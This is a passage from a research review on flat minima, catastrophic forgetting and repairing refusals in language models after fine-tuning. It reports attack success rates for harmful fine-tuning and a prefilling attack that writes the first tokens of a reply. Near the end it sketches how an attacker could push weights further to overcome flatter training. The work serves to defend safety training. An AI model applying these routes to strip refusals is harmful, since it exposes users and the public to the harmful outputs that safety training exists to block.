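Chen and colleagues go further and claim a strict correspondence across training methods, in which less damage from Gaussian noise means less forgetting during later fine-tuning. Their own results can test this claim. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText before any change, after noise of σ = 0.035 (a distance of 394), and after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, with two values per dataset for distances of 0.56 and 3.9.

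| Pre-training method | Before | Noise | C4 | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 3.51 / 8.53 | 3.39 / 7.64 | 3.59 / 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 3.23 / 8.64 | 3.21 / 8.10 | 3.20 / 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.10 / 8.26 | 3.10 / 5.88 | 3.11 / 5.55 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 4.97 | 4.24 / 10.42 | 3.25 / 11.79 | 4.32 / 11.72 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 3.40 / 7.60 | 3.34 / 7.47 | 3.35 / 7.87 |
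| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.15 / 6.69 | 3.17 / 4.57 | 3.17 / 5.18 |

(The table leaves out Alpaca because of the doubtful AdamW results described earlier.)

GO fits the claim. It withstands noise best and has the lowest loss on all three datasets at the longer distance.

A model that withstands noise better does not always withstand fine-tuning better. The model trained with light dropout has a much lower loss under noise than the AdamW model (4.97 against 7.41), yet it ends up 2 to 4 nats worse after every kind of fine-tuning. On C4 and code it is already clearly worse at the shorter distance. It has almost the same loss under noise as the model trained with SAM at ρ = 1, but after mathematics training its loss is 11.79, against 5.88 for the SAM model. Across all six models, the rank correlation between loss under noise and final loss after fine-tuning is 0.6 for C4 and about 0.5 for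 mathematics and code. With so few models, correlations of that size could easily be chance.

The best method also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. At the shorter distance, SAM with ρ = 1 adds 0.02 or 0.03 to the loss, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for GO. The shorter distance is probably more relevant, because the longer Alpaca run on Qwen2.5-7B was near this end of the scale after adjusting for model size. But SAM used twice as much compute.

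Chen and colleagues say they can't explain why dropout did so much worse than GO. Redundancy is one possible explanation. Suppose a model trained with dropout stores a feature in 100 copies and averages them. Independent noise in the copies mostly cancels, so its effect is ten times smaller than with a single copy. But fine-tuning can push all 100 copies the same way, and averaging doesn't reduce that shift. A model like this would look robust under random noise and still forget easily when fine-tuned. Nobody has checked whether this happened here.

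### Larger models

Watts and colleagues tested SAM on models with 20 to 150 million weights and then on one with about a billion. They trained the smaller models on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned each pre-trained model many times with different learning rates to compare forgetting at the same loss on the new task, because a model that learns less usually forgets less.

Among the 60-million-weight models with the most pre-training, further training on StarCoder, a dataset of code, raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 for the model pre-trained with AdamW and 0.1 for the one pre-trained with SAM. The gap was smallest for Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that Watts and colleagues think is closer to the original web text. Gaussian noise and four-bit quantization also damaged the SAM models less. In the runs with the most tokens, quantization did two to three times as much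 damage to the AdamW models as to the SAM models.

Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pre-training loss and found that the SAM models still forgot less. They were checking whether SAM had helped only because it learns more slowly and so stops short of the fragile stage of training.

The SAM models had lower curvature along the direction in which StarCoder training moved the weights. This is better evidence than a noise test because it measures curvature in the direction that did the damage. The quadratic approximation usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, whereas in the overtraining study its estimates could be far too low. Lower curvature along the training path could plausibly explain the gains, but the approximation isn't reliable enough to confirm this.

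A higher peak learning rate gave similar benefits without SAM's extra compute. Even a rate ten times the best one for the base model reduced quantization damage. Another option was to use SAM only while the learning rate decays, which added about 10% to the compute in a test on a 60-million-weight model.

Watts and colleagues used that last recipe on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training for 50 billion tokens with either the original recipe or SAM. The two models then averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on a set of benchmarks. After further training on new tasks, the SAM model's benchmark losses were smaller by these amounts:

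| Later change | Reduction in loss of benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Four-bit quantization | 40% |

The paper's results section includes a fourth dataset, MusicPile, among the successes, but its conclusion says SAM did not reduce forgetting there.

Yano and colleagues ran the largest test of a flatter starting point, training models of up to 8 billion weights without learning-rate decay. In their 1-billion-weight model, schedules with decay ended at two to three times the curvature of those without it. When they trained that model on 2 trillion tokens, constant learning rates still had a 0.7-point advantage after fine-tuning. Across schedules, curvature and fine-tuned performance had a correlation of −0.71, which is suggestive, but they compared only seven schedules.

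Other researchers look for flat solutions during fine-tuning. *5% > 100%* (2026) tests a method called FlatPO on language models with up to 13 billion weights, and *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) tests a version of LoRA on models such as RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million. These experiments mainly test whether a flat solution does better on the new task. A solution can be flat for the new task and still lie on a steep slope for an old one, so good results on the new task are weak evidence about forgetting.

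### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Pre-training for width is no use to someone who has already fine-tuned a model and found that it refuses less. Bach and colleagues try to repair such models with a small correction that takes curvature into account. They want to raise the loss on harmful text while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning task within 0.1 of where it was. The correction is

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

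where H is the Hessian of the loss on the benign task. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the correction in directions where the benign task is sensitive and lets it run further where the task hardly notices.

In an example with two weights, the benign loss has curvature 100 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and the harmful loss has slope 1 in both. The formula gives a step of (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by about 1.01 and the benign loss by 0.505. A plain gradient step that raises the harmful loss by the same amount is (0.505, 0.505), and it raises the benign loss by 12.9.

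Inverting the full Hessian of a language model is infeasible, so Bach and colleagues work only with the LoRA weights and approximate the inverse from about ten recorded steps and the resulting gradient changes. They repeat the correction three times, using 50 harmful prompts to compute its direction.

After LoRA training on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 25.5% of AdvBench requests, and the correction reduced this to 3.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.5%, and the mathematics score recovered from 60.2% to 75.1%. The correction was less complete after full fine-tuning, where Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 52.0% to 22.5%.

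The objective is a little odd, because a high loss on harmful text doesn't mean the model will refuse. A model that writes gibberish also has a high loss. In experiments by Bach and colleagues, a simpler method raised the loss on harmful text to 44 but still left the harmful response rate at 22%. The curvature correction raised the loss less and restored far more refusals.

It also improved the score under random noise. The corrected Qwen2.5-7B had a VISAGE score of 56.1, compared with 21.1 after ordinary LoRA training and 32.1 for the best rival defence. Part of that gain reflects fewer harmful answers at the trained weights, but the plotted curves also decline more slowly away from those weights, so some of the gain probably comes from a wider basin.

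The correction works less well against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first four tokens of the model's reply so that it doesn't begin with a refusal. The attack succeeded on 47.4% of requests to the original Llama-3.1-8B, 78.4% after LoRA training and 63.0% after the correction. That was the lowest rate among the defences, but a model that answers only 3% of plain requests harmfully can still fail on most requests when an attacker starts its reply.

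### Choosing gentler training examples

A developer can also try to prevent the damage by selecting which examples to train on. Bach and colleagues drop examples from each batch whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. They then measure the gradient for each remaining example and train on those whose gradient length is closest to the median. By default they keep a fifth of the batch.

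They trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, averaged over the stages:

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Medium gradients | Small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Small gradients kept the models safest but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with medium ones. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, medium gradients reduced Llama's attack success rate from 27.8% to 5.0%. The filtering increases the computation required by 51%.

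Many of the examples with large gradients have very short answers, such as a class label, where a chat model would normally write several sentences. Bach and colleagues think these examples pull the model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. Consistent with this, training on them moved its outputs closer to the pre-trained model's. Training on short answers could also make the model less likely to explain a refusal, so the filter might work simply by removing them.

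To rule out step size as the cause, they tried gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ASR only to 31.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which already rescales gradients before each step, so clipping may hardly have shortened the steps, and the comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest.

Selecting training examples by gradient size slows the narrowing of the safety basin but doesn't widen it. The VISAGE scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still fell after training on Dolly examples with medium gradients. An attacker who fine-tunes the model also chooses the data, so they would have no reason to use this filter.

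### Would a wider basin stop an attacker?

None of these experiments shows that a wider basin would protect safety training from harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested GO on a small model that had no refusal behavior. Watts and colleagues measured pre-training loss and performance on general benchmarks. The robustness tests on restored models covered random noise and prefilled replies, and in the preprint Bach and colleagues left adversarial training to future work. A direct test would give the same safety training to models pre-trained with AdamW, SAM and GO, then find the smallest amount of harmful fine-tuning that breaks each one, letting the attacker choose the data and learning rate.

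A better score under random noise is a poor substitute for that test. Consider the earlier toy model with 100 million weights, where ten directions have curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 0.0001. The curvatures add up to 11,000, with 10,000 from the flat directions. Making the flat directions ten times flatter reduces the total to 2,000. The model then tolerates random noise 2.3 times as large, but its worst-case tolerance stays the same.

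GO and SAM may well do better than this, because both also reward flattening the sharp directions. Watts and colleagues measured lower curvature along the StarCoder path, which is a good sign. But harmful fine-tuning may move the weights in other directions. Developers also have to add refusals after pre-training, which could create new sharp directions.

Chen and colleagues hope that larger models will eventually make fine-tuning safe by default. They argue that the guaranteed distance from randomized smoothing grows with σ, while the distance needed to learn a task of fixed complexity shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. At some size, a model could then learn new tasks without leaving the guaranteed region. They acknowledge that current models have not reached that size. The argument can't hold for every task, because a model can't learn to answer harmful requests inside a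 region where its refusals are guaranteed.

The attacker can also adapt. Suppose a training method cut the curvature of the refusal loss to a quarter of its original value in every direction. Under the quadratic approximation, the attacker would have to move the weights twice as far to do the same damage. The harmful ten-step run on Qwen2.5-7B moved them by 0.071, so the attacker would have to move them by about 0.14, perhaps by training for a few more steps or at a higher learning rate.
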